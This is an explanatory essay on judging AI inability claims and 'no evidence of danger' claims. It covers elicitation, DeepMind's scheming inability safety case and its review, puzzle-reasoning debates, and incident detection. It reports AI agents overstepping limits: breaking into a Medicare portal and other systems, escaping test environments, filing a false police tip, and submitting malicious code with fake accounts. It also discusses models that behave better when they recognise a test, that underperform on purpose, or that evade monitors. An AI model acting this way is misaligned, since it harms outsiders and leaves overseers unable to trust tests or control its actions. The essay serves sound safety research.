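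The easiest improvement is to tell the model in the prompt what the source is, for example that a list is an extract. The models handled plain statements of this kind far better than hints. If a mistaken "no" could hurt someone, as with a list of drugs a patient must not take, it is also worth telling the model to answer "unknown" when in doubt, even though it will sometimes do so needlessly.

A user can test a stronger model in a few minutes by copying the design of CROWN-QA. The user gives the model a complete list and asks about something that is not on it, then starts a new conversation, presents the same list as a selection of highlights, and asks again. If the model still answers no, it is not accounting for what the list leaves out.

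## How to judge a claim that an AI system cannot do something

People who say that an AI system cannot do something have usually seen it fail. In Walton's form, their argument is:

- If the system could do X, it would have done X in our test.
- It did not do X in our test.
- So the system cannot do X.

People who disagree about whether an AI system has an ability can usually agree that it failed the test, because there is a record of what it wrote. Their dispute is over the expectation premise, that a system with the ability would have passed.

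Suppose we think there is a 30% chance that a system can do X. If our test would reveal the ability 90% of the time, a failure lowers that chance to 4%. If the test would reveal it 40% of the time, a failure lowers the chance only to 20%.

### Why elicitation matters

Elicitation means getting an AI system to perform a task as well as it can. Testers can reword the instructions, let the system reason for longer before it answers, give it tools such as a web browser, train it further on similar tasks, or let it try many times. A language model that fails a task under one set of conditions may do it easily under another, unlike a good chess player, who plays well however we phrase the invitation. Poor elicitation therefore weakens the expectation premise.

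In *Humanity's First Exam*, Kelly, Kementsietsidis and colleagues (2026) asked models 544 questions that most people find easy, such as how many coffee mugs in a picture have no steam rising from them. Google's Gemini 3.6 Flash answered 55% correctly on a single try with its reasoning set to the minimum, and 84% with it set to high. A tester who used only the minimum setting would have badly underestimated the model.

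One kind of elicitation does not bring out every ability. Kelly and colleagues grouped similar questions in fours and scored a model by the share of groups in which it answered every question correctly. When they lowered the reasoning setting of a stronger model, Gemini 4 Carbon, from high to low, its score fell from 98% to 55% on mathematical and rule-following questions, but only from 70% to 67% on questions about pictures. More reasoning does little for a model that has misread the picture, so a tester might have to try another method, such as giving it a tool for enlarging part of the image.

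Repeated tries matter when a system succeeds only occasionally, because a single try will probably miss the ability. But if the request is badly worded, the wording may cause every failure, so further failures soon stop adding much evidence that the system lacks the ability.

How hard testers should try depends on what they want to claim. To find out whether an ordinary user will get good medical advice from a chatbot, they should ask questions the way ordinary users do. To claim that nobody could get the system to do something dangerous, they need to try at least as hard as a skilled person with plenty of time and money would.

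### Inability arguments in safety cases

Developers sometimes use the claim that an AI system cannot do something to argue that the system is safe. A safety case is a structured argument, backed by evidence, that a system is safe enough for a stated use. Engineers have long written safety cases for aircraft and nuclear plants. *A Structured Approach to Safety Case Construction for AI Systems* (Lee, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) divides a safety case into claims, the evidence for them, and the arguments that connect the two.

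An inability argument is the part of a safety case meant to show that the system is incapable of causing the harm in question. If it succeeds, the developer doesn't also have to show that the system is well behaved or that its safeguards would stop a determined user.

As Lee and colleagues point out, it is harder to show that an AI model cannot do something than to show the same of an aircraft. Engineers design an aircraft to a specification and know roughly what each part will do, whereas AI developers train a model first and discover its abilities afterwards. A new prompt or further training can then reveal or add others, so no list of a model's abilities can be assumed complete.

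### DeepMind's argument that its model could not scheme

In 2025 Mary Phuong and colleagues at Google DeepMind published an inability argument about scheming, or covertly pursuing goals that a system's developers did not intend. They argued that the company's model Gemini 2.5 Pro could not cause severe harm by scheming even if it had such goals.

They argue that a scheming model would need both stealth as good as that of the most skilled humans and at least basic situational awareness to cause severe harm. Situational awareness includes knowing facts about itself and its surroundings and being able to use them. They then argue that Gemini 2.5 Pro lacked at least one of these abilities.

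The first step is a comparison with employees. Phuong and colleagues reasoned that ordinary oversight has stopped all but the most skilled people from sabotaging or taking over the companies they work for, so a model under similar oversight would need to be as skilled as those people to succeed.

For the second step, they used five tests of stealth and eleven of situational awareness. One stealth test checked whether the model could do something it wasn't allowed to do and then hide the evidence. Another checked whether it could get forbidden content past a monitoring program, and a third whether it could influence a person's decision unnoticed. Most of the situational awareness tests gave the model a computer task that it could finish only if it realised it had to change a settings file.

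Gemini 2.5 Pro did poorly on the tests of covering its tracks and evading the monitor, and it failed many of the tests of situational awareness. The results on influencing decisions were less reassuring, because models swayed people 35% to 56% of the time without being caught.

### What the outside reviewers found

Barrett, Bloomfield and colleagues (2026) examined the argument independently in *Lessons from External Review of DeepMind's Scheming Inability Safety Case*. Six reviewers spent about a day a week on it for three months. DeepMind clarified its main claim before they started and had a chance to comment on a draft, but was otherwise little involved.

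The reviewers found that the eleven tests of situational awareness amounted to about three distinct tests. Nine checked whether the model would notice that it had to change a settings file. The other two involved repairing a broken tool and finding information in logs.

This overlap makes a large difference. Suppose there is a 30% chance that a model has situational awareness, each test has a 30% chance of revealing the ability if it exists, and the model fails all eleven tests. If the tests were independent, a model with the ability would fail them all only 2% of the time, and the chance that this model has it would drop below 1%. If the eleven tests overlap so much that they amount to only three independent ones, a model with the ability would fail them all 34% of the time, and the chance that this model has it would still be 13%.

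The stealth tests also provided less evidence than their number suggests. The reviewers judged that only the tests of covering tracks and evading the monitor meaningfully supported DeepMind's claim, and that two of the other three were weak evidence against it. The remaining one tested rule-breaking as part of a long-term strategy, and a stealthy model might still fail it because it plans badly.

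Barrett and colleagues think the same problem affects the tests of situational awareness. A model might understand its situation but fail because it gives up too soon or uses its tools badly. The tests also took place mostly within a single session, so they would not reveal what a system that keeps notes between sessions could gradually learn about its surroundings. A model might also underperform on purpose. DeepMind acknowledged this possibility, but the reviewers object that the company did not rule it out.

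They combined these points into what they call a counter-case, a structured argument that DeepMind's tests could not adequately show that the abilities were absent. They accept that the results moderately support the narrow claim that the model does not reliably do these things in these tests, but they think the results only weakly support the claim that matters for safety, that the model lacks the abilities in actual use.

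Part of the objection applies to any set of tests. The reviewers note that engineers of systems that could cause severe harm typically have to show that the chance of failure is around one in a billion, and that no known method can show this just by observing how a system behaves. By the rule of three, it would take about three billion tests without a failure to bring the upper limit on that chance down to one in a billion.

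They also dispute the first step of DeepMind's argument by citing severe harms that involved no stealth. In July 2024 a faulty update from the security company CrowdStrike crashed 8.5 million Windows computers and cost the United Kingdom alone an estimated $2 billion or more. In August 2012 a software error at the trading firm Knight Capital sent more than four million orders to the stock market in 45 minutes, and the firm lost over $460 million.

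These examples are weaker than they look. The reviewers define severe harm as losses above $1 billion, at least 100 deaths or thousands of casualties, and Knight Capital lost less than $500 million. The CrowdStrike failure meets their definition, but DeepMind has elsewhere described severe harm as serious enough "to significantly harm humanity", and it isn't obvious that a day of crashed computers did that. DeepMind could have avoided this part of the dispute by defining "severe harm" in its safety case.

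### In DeepMind's defence

Phuong and colleagues at DeepMind had already listed many of these problems. They warned that the tests might be too specific, that better elicitation might improve the results, and that they had compared the models with very few people. They called some of their pass marks "somewhat arbitrary". They nevertheless expected their conclusion to hold in the near future. They also published the tests so that others could check them or try harder. Barrett and colleagues praise this openness and say that the gaps they found reflect the state of the field rather than a failing specific to DeepMind.

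DeepMind's argument is also stronger if scheming requires both stealth and situational awareness, because a model that lacks either one can't scheme. Suppose the tests leave a 20% chance that the model has enough stealth and a 20% chance that it has enough situational awareness. If these are independent, the chance that it has both is only 4%. However, poor elicitation could hide both abilities at once, and then the chance that it has both could be close to 20%.

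The reviewers' criticisms are more serious if DeepMind used the safety case to decide whether to put a system into use than if it meant the case as exploratory research. The reviewers applied the standards for the first purpose but could not tell which one DeepMind had in mind. Moderate evidence for a narrow claim is a respectable result for a research paper, but it would be a poor basis for giving a model access to systems that billions of people depend on, unless the company had other protections.

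### Apple's puzzles

The best-known recent claim about what AI cannot do came from Apple researchers in June 2025. *The Illusion of Thinking* (Shojaee, Mirzadeh and colleagues, 2025) used puzzles of gradually increasing difficulty to test reasoning models, which write out a long chain of reasoning before they answer.

One puzzle was the Tower of Hanoi, in which the player moves a stack of disks from one peg to another. The player can move only one disk at a time and can never put a larger disk on a smaller one. With *n* disks, the shortest solution takes 2ⁿ − 1 moves, so five disks need 31 moves, eight need 255 and ten need 1,023. Another was River Crossing, in which pairs of people have to cross a river in a small boat under rules about who can be left with whom. The other two involved swapping rows of checkers and restacking blocks.

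The models included Claude 3.7 Sonnet, DeepSeek-R1 and o3-mini. Each one could solve small puzzles but almost always failed beyond a certain size. Near that size, the models' reasoning also started to get shorter, although Claude and DeepSeek could write up to 64,000 tokens (words or pieces of words) and were mostly well below that limit. When the researchers put a correct method for the Tower of Hanoi in the prompt, the models still failed at about the same size.

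Shojaee and colleagues suggested that current approaches might be running into "fundamental barriers to generalizable reasoning", but acknowledged that their puzzles were a narrow sample of reasoning tasks. Their suggestion relies on the expectation premise that a model capable of general reasoning would have solved the larger puzzles under these conditions.

### The replies

*The Illusion of the Illusion of Thinking* (Lawsen, 2025), a reply that credits the AI model Claude Opus with most of the writing, attacked that premise. Its most damaging point concerned River Crossing. The Apple researchers had used a three-person boat in all the larger puzzles, and had marked the models wrong for failing to solve puzzles with six or more pairs, which have no solution with a boat that size.

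Lawsen also argued that the models ran out of room to write their answers. A list of moves for the Tower of Hanoi takes about ten tokens per move, so 13 disks would need about 82,000 tokens, more than the 64,000 available. But most models failed before they reached nine disks, and the 255 moves for eight disks need only about 2,600 tokens. Lawsen conceded this and suggested that models were choosing to stop early, as one had written "to avoid making this too long, I'll stop here".

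Finally, Lawsen asked several models for a short computer program that would solve the Tower of Hanoi with 15 disks. They nearly always succeeded, though Lawsen ran too few trials to give a precise success rate. This shows that the models could produce the method, but not that they could work it out themselves, because the puzzle is a standard exercise for programming students and its solution is widely available online.

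Dellibarda Varela, Romero-Sorozabal and colleagues (2025), in *Rethinking the Illusion of Thinking*, tested these explanations on Gemini 2.5 Pro. To get around any limit on length, they asked for only a few moves at a time, continuing each time from where the model had stopped. It still had trouble at about eight disks. Two copies of the model working on the puzzle together did worse, and often moved disks back and forth without making progress.

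In River Crossing, by contrast, the model reliably got as many as 100 pairs across with a four-person boat when Dellibarda Varela and colleagues used only solvable puzzles. It struggled most with four or five pairs and a three-person boat, which allows very few solutions. A puzzle's size was therefore a poor guide to its difficulty. The Apple researchers' results for six or more pairs were not evidence about reasoning, because those puzzles had no solution.

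### Failing a test and lacking an ability

The impossible puzzles were a fault in the test. But Gemini 2.5 Pro still had trouble with eight disks when it had only a few moves to write at a time, so that weakness was real, at least in that model.

But the failure may have come from slips in carrying out a long procedure rather than from not understanding it. A model that gets each move right 99.9% of the time will solve the puzzle 77% of the time with eight disks, 36% with ten and 2% with twelve. Its results would seem to collapse even though its accuracy on each move stayed the same.

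A constant rate of slips does not fully explain the failures, however. Claude 3.7 Sonnet made more than 100 correct moves with ten disks, but with twelve it made a mistake before the fiftieth move. If the rate were constant, the first mistake should come at about the same point, on average, in both puzzles. Something about the larger puzzle seems to have made even the early moves harder.

Whether the models "could solve" the Tower of Hanoi therefore depends on what we mean by "solve". Many of them could write a program that solves it, and with a tool for running programs they could have produced every move. Without tools, they could not reliably list several hundred moves. An employer who needs the puzzle solved would care only about what the models can do with tools, while a psychologist studying how models reason might care more about what they can do without them.

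Errors in a test's answer key can similarly make an AI system seem unable to do something it can do. *The Answer Is Not the Argument* (2026) reports a close review of 99 physics questions from *Humanity's Last Exam*, a well-known test of expert knowledge. For 16 of them, the official answer was incorrect or physically impossible. A model that answered all 99 correctly would have scored about 84%, and someone who trusted the key would have concluded that it could not answer the other 16.

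A refusal is not evidence that an AI system can't do a task. In the tests by Kelly and colleagues, Claude Opus 5.5 refused to answer 1.6% of the time, although the questions were harmless. They counted each refusal as a failure, which is reasonable for measuring how useful a model is, but the model may have been able to answer the questions it refused.

### What later models did

Even a well-designed test shows only what the tested models could do. Claude 3.7 Sonnet could not solve River Crossing with three pairs and a boat for two, although this puzzle can be solved in just eleven moves. Gemini 2.5 Pro, which came out soon afterwards, had little difficulty with it.

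Later results count against the suggestion about fundamental barriers. Seventeen months after the Apple paper, AI had helped to produce computer-checked proofs on the Navier–Stokes problem and of the Riemann hypothesis, two of the most famous problems in mathematics. Kelly and colleagues mention both. In their own tests on simpler tasks, OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra, working without tools, answered 98% of the groups of mathematical and rule-following questions correctly on every try.

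The later results undermine the inference from the failures of a few models to a limit on the whole approach. They do not prove that the 2025 models could have solved the larger puzzles, and the claim that Gemini 2.5 Pro has trouble with eight disks may still be true.

### How often papers test outdated models

Researchers often test particular models and draw conclusions about AI in general. In *Frontier Lag*, Gringras and Salahshoor (2026) searched a database for papers about language models published between January 2022 and April 2026, and found 18,574 that tested a named model on a task in a field such as medicine, law or coding. They estimated that 52.5% of the abstracts drew conclusions about "AI" in general.

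To measure how outdated the models were, the researchers used the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines results from many tests into one scale. They compared the best model in each paper with the best one publicly available when the paper's tests were run. The median paper was 10.45 points behind, about 1.3 times the difference between Claude 3.7 Sonnet and the later, larger Claude Opus 4.5. The lag was growing by about four points a year.

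The size of the gap is uncertain because only 18% of the papers that Gringras and Salahshoor could read in full gave the date of the tests. For the rest, they assumed that the tests took place 180 days before publication. Among the 746 papers that gave a date and tested a model with a score on the index, the median gap was only 3.5 points. But researchers who record the date may also choose models more carefully, so the true figure for all papers could lie between 3.5 points and the overall estimate.

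Most papers also reported little about elicitation. Among the papers available in full text on models with a reasoning mode, 21% reported whether it was on. Only about 1% of papers reported every setting that applied to their model. So readers usually can't tell whether a failure came from the model or from how the researchers used it.

Gringras and Salahshoor illustrate how much this could matter with SWE-bench Verified, a test of fixing faults in real software. Claude Opus 4.6 solved 80.8% of the problems at its maximum reasoning setting. From there, they work down to 9.9% through nine changes for the worse, such as an older model, less reasoning and no tools. The result is only illustrative, because they had to estimate six of the nine steps and the other three involved switching to an older model. The experiment with Gemini 3.6 Flash is better evidence about elicitation because only the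 reasoning setting changed.

They use an imaginary paper to show how the problem could spread. Researchers test GPT-4o mini, a small and cheap model, without reasoning, tools or web search, and write in the abstract that language models fail at clinical diagnosis. A newspaper reports that "AI fails at clinical diagnosis". A doctor who reads the article may decide that no AI system is worth trying.

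Gringras and Salahshoor did not repeat any of the tests with better models, so they don't know how many conclusions would change. They also checked whether papers with negative conclusions used more outdated models than papers with positive ones, and found no evidence of this. So there is no sign that researchers choose weak models to make AI look bad.

Tests of outdated models are better evidence of what current AI can do than of what it can't. If an old model can summarise a contract accurately, a better one probably can too, but an old model's failure is weak evidence that its successors will fail. A reader who gives old successes and failures equal weight will underestimate what current AI can do.

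### Succeeding once and succeeding every time

The word "cannot" can mean that a system never succeeds or that it does not succeed reliably. Kelly and colleagues measured both. They tested 18 models on 136 groups of four similar questions, and each model answered each question six times. From those answers, they calculated how often a model would get all 16 answers right if it tried each of the four questions in a group four times. The table shows five of the models.

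| Model | Right on a single try | Right at least once in 16 | Right all 16 times |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-6.2 Astra | 98% | 100% | 92% |
| Claude Fable 5.2 | 93% | 100% | 74% |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 91% | 99% | 63% |
| GPT-6 Luna | 75% | 99% | 26% |
| Gemini 3.5 Flash-Lite | 69% | 99% | 19% |

The models differ widely in the last column, although they look almost equally good in the third. Kelly and colleagues chose questions that some model had already got wrong, so these figures overstate how often models fail at everyday tasks.

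They conclude that when leading models fail easy tasks, the cause is rarely a lack of ability, since nearly every model got at least one answer right in nearly every group. That test is too generous, because a model passes it by answering one of the four questions correctly, even if it always gets the other three wrong. Gemini 3.5 Flash-Lite would fail about 16% of the individual questions on all four tries. Luck can also help, since a model with a one in four chance of guessing each answer would be right at least once in 16 tries 99% of the time.

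A question that a model gets wrong every time is a better sign of a missing ability. On average, about half of the shortfall in the last column came from such questions, and the rest came from questions that a model sometimes got right. Kelly and colleagues also found that different models often failed the same question in a group. This suggests that something about the question is hard for models, although the question could occasionally be faulty.

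Which score matters depends on the use. A hospital needs software that reads drug labels to be right every time, so even an occasional mistake is a reason not to rely on it. Someone judging whether a model could help with an attack should look at the best score, because an attacker may be able to try many times. A model that succeeds in 1% of tries has a 99% chance of succeeding at least once in 500 tries. This helps only an attacker who can recognise a success and survive the failures. An untrained person given 499 wrong sets of instructions and one right one may not know which to follow.

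If an AI system can't do something reliably, that is a good reason not to depend on it, but often a poor reason to think it is harmless.

### Steps for judging the claim

1. **Write down exactly which system failed, and when.** "Gemini 2.5 Pro, without tools, in 2025" is a claim that someone can check. "AI can't reason" is not.

2. **Decide what "cannot" means.** If the question is whether to rely on the system, look for how often it succeeds. If the question is whether it could ever do the thing, look for its best result over many tries.

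3. **Check that the test was passable.** Look for a person or another system that has passed it. If nobody has, check a few of the tasks by hand for impossible puzzles and wrong answers.

4. **Compare the testers' effort with the effort a real user would make.** Look for the reasoning setting, the tools, the number of tries and any further training. If a paper does not report these, assume that a better result may be possible.

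5. **Estimate the detection probability.** One way is to give the same test, under the same conditions, to a system that is known to have the ability. This is like sinking a similar hull to check the sonar. If that system also fails, the test cannot show that another system lacks the ability.

6. **Count the different kinds of test, not the number of tests.** Eleven failures for the same reason are not much better than one.

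7. **Give the conclusion an expiry date.** A claim about a system's abilities may stop being justified even if it was justified when the testers made it.

An expiry date depends partly on events. The testers should retest the model when the developer updates it, when someone connects it to new tools or gives it a memory, or when it is released to a new group of users. Lee and colleagues warn that a company that builds a product on another company's model may not know that the model has changed. The claim can also expire when the model stays the same, because someone may find a better way to prompt it.

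Barrett and colleagues recommend that developers state these conditions in advance and say how long they expect the safety case to last. This matters especially for situational awareness, because some of the skills behind it make a model more useful, and developers are trying to improve them.

A rough calculation can supply the date. Suppose a model scores 30 on a test, a score of 60 would be worrying, and new models gain about 15 points a year. If better elicitation might add 10 points, the remaining margin is 20 points, and new models would gain that much in about 16 months. Progress can speed up, so it would be sensible to test again well before then. DeepMind similarly sets an alert threshold below the level of ability that it considers dangerous. If a model does not reach the threshold, the company assumes that any model it develops before the next regular round of tests will stay below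 the dangerous level.

When the date passes, the old failure is no longer good evidence about the current system. We should not conclude from this that the system can now do X, so somebody has to run the test again.

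## How to judge a claim that there is no evidence of danger from AI

The claim that there is no evidence of danger from AI could mean any of three things, and each depends on a different expectation premise.

| What people report | What they conclude | What has to be true |
|---|---|---|
| Nobody has recorded a serious harm from AI | AI has not caused one | By now, someone would have noticed the harm, traced it to AI and made it public |
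| Testers saw no misbehaviour | The system will behave well in use | The tests resemble real use, and the testers would have spotted misbehaviour |
| No good evidence supports forecasts of a catastrophe | No catastrophe is coming | If one were coming, good evidence of it would already exist |

It is easy to confuse claims about a model's record, its test results and the danger from later models. On its release day, a model has harmed no customers, but only because hardly any have used it. A model can also pass every test while it remains uncertain whether its successors will be dangerous.

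Even a carefully worded claim can be misread. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Opus 5.5 says that the company has "not found evidence of a critical-severity jailbreak", meaning an especially serious way of getting around the model's safeguards. A reader who remembers this as "there is no serious jailbreak" has assumed that skilled people searched hard enough to find one if it existed.

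### Harm that nobody has reported yet

On 1 September 2026 there was no public evidence that an AI agent had hacked an Australian government system, although one had done so more than ten weeks earlier.

Information Age's *Inside OpenAI's Medicare breach* (2026) gives a timeline based on emails and text messages released to the Australian parliament. Early on 19 June, an internal OpenAI agent without the usual safeguards was researching medical spending. After failing to get non-public data from one health agency, it broke into a statistics portal for Medicare, the public health insurance scheme, and retrieved public and non-public data.

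OpenAI took up to 54 days to find the breach, which its security team had documented by 12 August after reviewing billions of evaluation and training runs. It took another 29 days to report it, emailing the agency responsible on 10 September at an address meant for tips from the public. The agency's staff noticed the email the next day, and the prime minister's office heard about the breach nine days after the email was sent. *Australian prime minister says it took 'way too long'* (Kobie, 2026) reports the prime minister's complaint about the delay.

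In a similar case in Philadelphia on 18 July, Anthropic's model Claude Haiku 4.5 was making up and carrying out example tasks on randomly chosen web pages. One page was about an unsolved murder and had a police tip form. The model submitted an invented account of seeing someone who matched the description near the scene, although the page didn't describe anyone. Anthropic had told the model not to submit anything destructive but had not forbidden it to submit forms.

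According to Novaknown's *Claude Was Told Not to Submit Anything Destructive* (2026), Anthropic found the false homicide tip that Claude had sent to Philadelphia police in its test logs on 28 September. Fortune's *After Anthropic's Claude AI submits a false tip* (2026) reports that the police learned of the tip on 7 October and then found it in their own records, marked as spam. Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Says Its Claude Model Sent Philadelphia Police a False Homicide Tip* (2026) quotes the police calling the delay "unacceptable".

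In both cases, the people affected learned what had happened a little over eighty days later. Suppose that incidents happen at random about once every 100 days, and that each takes 80 days to become public. Someone who looks back over the last 90 days can see only the incidents from the first ten of those days. The chance of seeing none is 90%, compared with 41% if every incident became public at once. Someone who began with a 50% belief that such incidents were happening, and saw none in those 90 days, should lower that belief only to 48%. Without the delay, they should lower it to 29%.

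The delay matters much less over a longer period. A year with no known incidents would lower the same belief to about 5% with the delay and 3% without it. A claim that there have been no incidents is safer if it ends far enough back that incidents of this kind would usually have surfaced by now. In early December 2026, for example, "no known incidents up to mid-September" would be safer than "no known incidents to date".

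### Incidents that might never surface

A delay of eighty days is typical only of these two incidents, both of which were discovered. Incidents that nobody discovers have no recorded delay, so the average delay for known incidents is probably too low.

The Philadelphia police had the false tip, but nothing in its wording suggested that an AI system had written it. A researcher searching police files for harm done by AI would have missed it. The evidence that identified the author was in Anthropic's logs, which the police could not see. As with BSE, some harms could also take years to appear, or be mistaken for something ordinary.

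Companies can also miss incidents when they search their own logs. On 21 July 2026 OpenAI disclosed that several of its models had escaped from a test environment and broken into systems at Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and data. *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations*, published by Anthropic, explains that this disclosure led Anthropic to review its own tests. The review found three cases in which a Claude model had broken into a real organisation's systems.

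That review covered about 141,000 transcripts, those in which Anthropic believed Claude could have reached the internet. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026) reports that in August, while collecting transcripts for METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI systems, staff noticed another set in which the model had had internet access. The review had missed this set, which contained a fourth break-in, from January.

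Anthropic then widened the search to about 481 million transcripts. A first scan flagged 9.2 million of them for signs of internet access, and Claude reviewed those. The search found the same four incidents and no others of similar or worse severity.

Finding the four known incidents again is a useful check on the search, but four is a small number. A search that caught only 47% of incidents would still catch all four 5% of the time. All four also happened in tests that the same outside partner built, with the same faulty internet connection, and Anthropic knew about them when it designed the wider search. The check is therefore better evidence that the search finds break-ins like these than that it finds other kinds of incident.

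Anthropic published this result on 9 September, nineteen days before it found the Philadelphia tip. The tip doesn't contradict the result, because a false tip is less serious than a break-in. But Bot Mutiny reports that Anthropic's October disclosure also described Claude models exploiting software flaws on outside servers. How much reassurance we can take from a search that found nothing "of similar or worse severity" depends a good deal on how the searchers judged severity.

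The public record is good evidence that AI has not caused an enormous disaster. If an AI agent had shut down a country's hospitals, people would have noticed within hours, though finding the cause might have taken longer. We can learn much less from the record about quiet intrusions into computers that few people watch.

### Ten thousand clean tests

Companies can test a system before releasing it instead of waiting for harm. Suppose a company runs 10,000 tests and sees no failure. By the rule of three, the 95% upper limit for the failure rate is about 0.03%. At that limit, a system used ten million times a day would fail about 3,000 times a day.

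The true number may be far lower. The table shows how often 10,000 tests would reveal nothing at different failure rates.

| True failure rate | Chance that all 10,000 tests are clean | Failures per day in ten million uses |
|---|---|---|
| 1 in 1,000 | less than 0.01% | 10,000 |
| 1 in 10,000 | 37% | 1,000 |
| 1 in 100,000 | 90% | 100 |
| 1 in 1 million | 99% | 10 |

The tests almost rule out the top row but can hardly distinguish between the bottom two. The company would need 30 million tests without a failure to bring the upper limit down to one failure a day.

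How much this matters depends on how serious each failure is. Even one break-in at a hospital would be unacceptable, though a thousand clumsy answers a day might be acceptable in a popular product.

The calculation also assumes that the tests resemble real use. Suppose that 1% of uses are long tasks in which the system works alone with access to the internet. If the company's tests match this mix, only 100 of them cover such tasks, and the upper limit for those tasks is about 3%. If the tests are all short questions, they set no limit on failures in long tasks, however many the company runs.

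An average failure rate can hide a much higher rate under particular conditions. Anthropic's four break-ins amount to about one for every 120 million transcripts searched, but most of those transcripts did not involve a cybersecurity test with a live internet connection. In July 2026, the UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests AI models, tested Claude Mythos 5 under those conditions. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026) states that the model took unsanctioned actions affecting real people or organisations in nine of 43 runs.

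AISI had also switched off the safeguards against hacking that Anthropic builds into its generally released models. The nine runs are therefore weak evidence of how often an ordinary customer would see such behaviour, just as tests with short questions don't reliably show what an unattended agent will do.

Similar differences between testing and real use have misled people outside AI safety. *AI as Normal Technology*, an essay by Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor published by the Knight First Amendment Institute, describes a tool for predicting sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection. The tool did well in its developer's tests but missed two thirds of cases in hospitals.

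### What AISI found about Claude models

UK AISI gave Mythos 5 a security exercise in which it had to retrieve a protected piece of data from a simulated network. In the worst run, the model instead tried to reach its goal through a real software developer who had nothing to do with the exercise. It submitted malicious code to the developer's project and created fake accounts to press for the code to be accepted. AISI's *Investigating alignment failures in AISI's incident* (2026) says that no real-world harm resulted.

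Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues (2026), in *Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's behaviour*, then tested whether this was a freak event. They wrote 100 simulated scenarios in which a model must complete a security exercise it has already failed several times. They counted how often each model tried to deliver malicious code to an outsider. When a model didn't try, they looked in its written reasoning for the main reason.

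| Model | Runs | Tried to deliver malicious code | Main reason for not doing so |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Mythos 5 | 500 | 60% | Practical obstacles |
| GPT-6 Astra | 300 | 32% | Out of scope or harmful |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 200 | 8% | Practical obstacles |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 500 | 7% | Out of scope or harmful |
| Claude Opus 5 | 500 | 1% | Out of scope or harmful |
| Claude Mythos 5.1 | 300 | 0.3% | Out of scope or harmful |
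| Claude Opus 5.5 | 300 | 0% | Out of scope or harmful |
| GPT-5.5 | 500 | 0% | Practical obstacles |

The two zeros at the bottom have different causes. Opus 5.5 usually stopped because it judged the attack to be wrong or outside its task, whereas GPT-5.5 usually stopped because it met or expected a practical difficulty, such as being unable to open an account. GPT-5.5 might therefore attack if the task were easier or the model more capable. OpenAI's later models did attack more often.

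Claude models released after Mythos 5 attacked much less than it did. Opus 5.5 did not attack in any of its 300 runs, so the rule of three would put the upper limit on its attack rate in such scenarios at 1%, or somewhat higher because the runs used each of the 100 scenarios three times.

However, the newer Claude models also wrote much more often that they might be in an alignment test, which checks whether a model stays within the limits it has been given. Mythos 5 did so in only 2% of runs. Järviniemi and colleagues conclude that they cannot be confident the newer models behaved well because they were better aligned, rather than because they were more aware of being tested.

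### Why recognising a test weakens the result

If a model behaves well whenever it detects signs of a test, we would see no bad behavior in those tests whether or not it behaves well at other times. To learn much about how it behaves when it treats a situation as real, we need runs in which it does not detect such signs.

Suppose a model recognises the test in 98% of runs and never attacks in those, but attacks in 60% of the rest, which was Mythos 5's overall rate. Testers would see attacks in only 1.2% of runs. In 300 runs, the model would fail to recognise the test in only about six. Even if it attacked in none of those six, the upper limit for its rate of attack when unaware of the test would be 39%, rather than the 1% that testers would get by counting all 300 runs.

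These figures are invented. The real ones are difficult to measure because a model can recognise a test without writing that it has. When Järviniemi and colleagues asked Mythos 5 afterwards what its task had been for, 45% of its answers identified an alignment test. The question itself may have prompted the idea, so this result doesn't show how often the model had thought so during the task. The true figure could be higher or lower than 45%.

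A model that doubts whether its surroundings are real may also behave *worse*. In 89% of runs, GPT-6 Astra wrote that the results of its actions were fabricated. It may have attacked people in the simulation because it thought they didn't exist, in which case its 32% overstates the danger to real people.

A model's statement that its targets are simulated is not a good reason to dismiss an attack. In July, Mythos 5 said this about a real developer. It often argued, for example, that the project must be a planted target because it contained a file of instructions for an AI coding assistant, but many human programmers use such files too. Järviniemi and colleagues recommend treating misbehaviour as important evidence even when the model writes that nothing around it is real.

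Asking a model what it would do is not an adequate substitute for testing its behaviour. Järviniemi and colleagues recreated the July incident in simulation and inserted up to sixteen facts into the notes Mythos 5 had kept on its progress, each indicating that the developer was a real outsider. With all sixteen included, the model usually said, when asked, that an attack would harm a real person, but it still continued the attack in every run. When the researchers also added a section headed "DO NOT ATTACK", it continued in three of 25 runs.

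### How to separate training from awareness

XenoSpectrum's *Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5 Used Fake Accounts to Push Malicious Code* (2026) reports that Anthropic and AISI disagree about whether training or awareness explains the newer models' better behaviour. Järviniemi and colleagues leave the question open but suspect that awareness explains part of the improvement in Opus 5.5.

If better training is responsible, a newer model should still rarely attack when it believes the situation is real, whereas it should attack more often if awareness is responsible.

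The simplest check is to compare a model's behaviour in runs where it mentions being in a test with its behaviour in runs where it doesn't. This takes many runs, since those without a mention may be rare. The comparison can also mislead, because a model that thinks harder about its situation may be more likely to notice both that it is in a test and that its target is out of bounds. It would then attack less often in the runs where it mentions a test, even if suspecting a test had no effect on its behaviour.

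An experiment avoids this problem by changing what the model believes. Testers can make the simulation more realistic until the model stops suspecting a test, then see whether attacks become more common. They can also add hints of a test for a model that doesn't usually suspect one. If hints alone made Mythos 5 stop attacking, that would show awareness can produce the improvement, but not that it did so in the newer models.

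Researchers can also intervene inside the model. In 2025 Anthropic weakened patterns inside Claude Sonnet 4.5 that seemed to represent the idea of being tested, and the model misbehaved somewhat more often. One difficulty is that weakening those patterns may also affect other parts of the model's thinking.

Monitoring real use would provide the most direct evidence, because nobody has to make the situation seem real. But models can also mistake real use for a simulation. OpenAI reported signs of this in 0.76% of its internal use of a model. Monitoring can also miss harmful actions. Järviniemi and colleagues note that in an earlier incident at Anthropic, the company's monitor would probably not have flagged Mythos 5, because the model's mistaken reasoning made its actions look harmless.

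Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026) argues that severe, general misalignment that the company has failed to notice is very unlikely. It cites clean test results, experience with earlier models, adversarially designed training experiments, and how the company trained the models in question. It also lists as a limitation that models may recognise tests more often than the company believes. Several kinds of evidence are better than one, but the evidence from outside the tests would add less than it seems to if a model that hid its aims in tests could also make that evidence misleading.

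### What evidence should we expect before a catastrophe?

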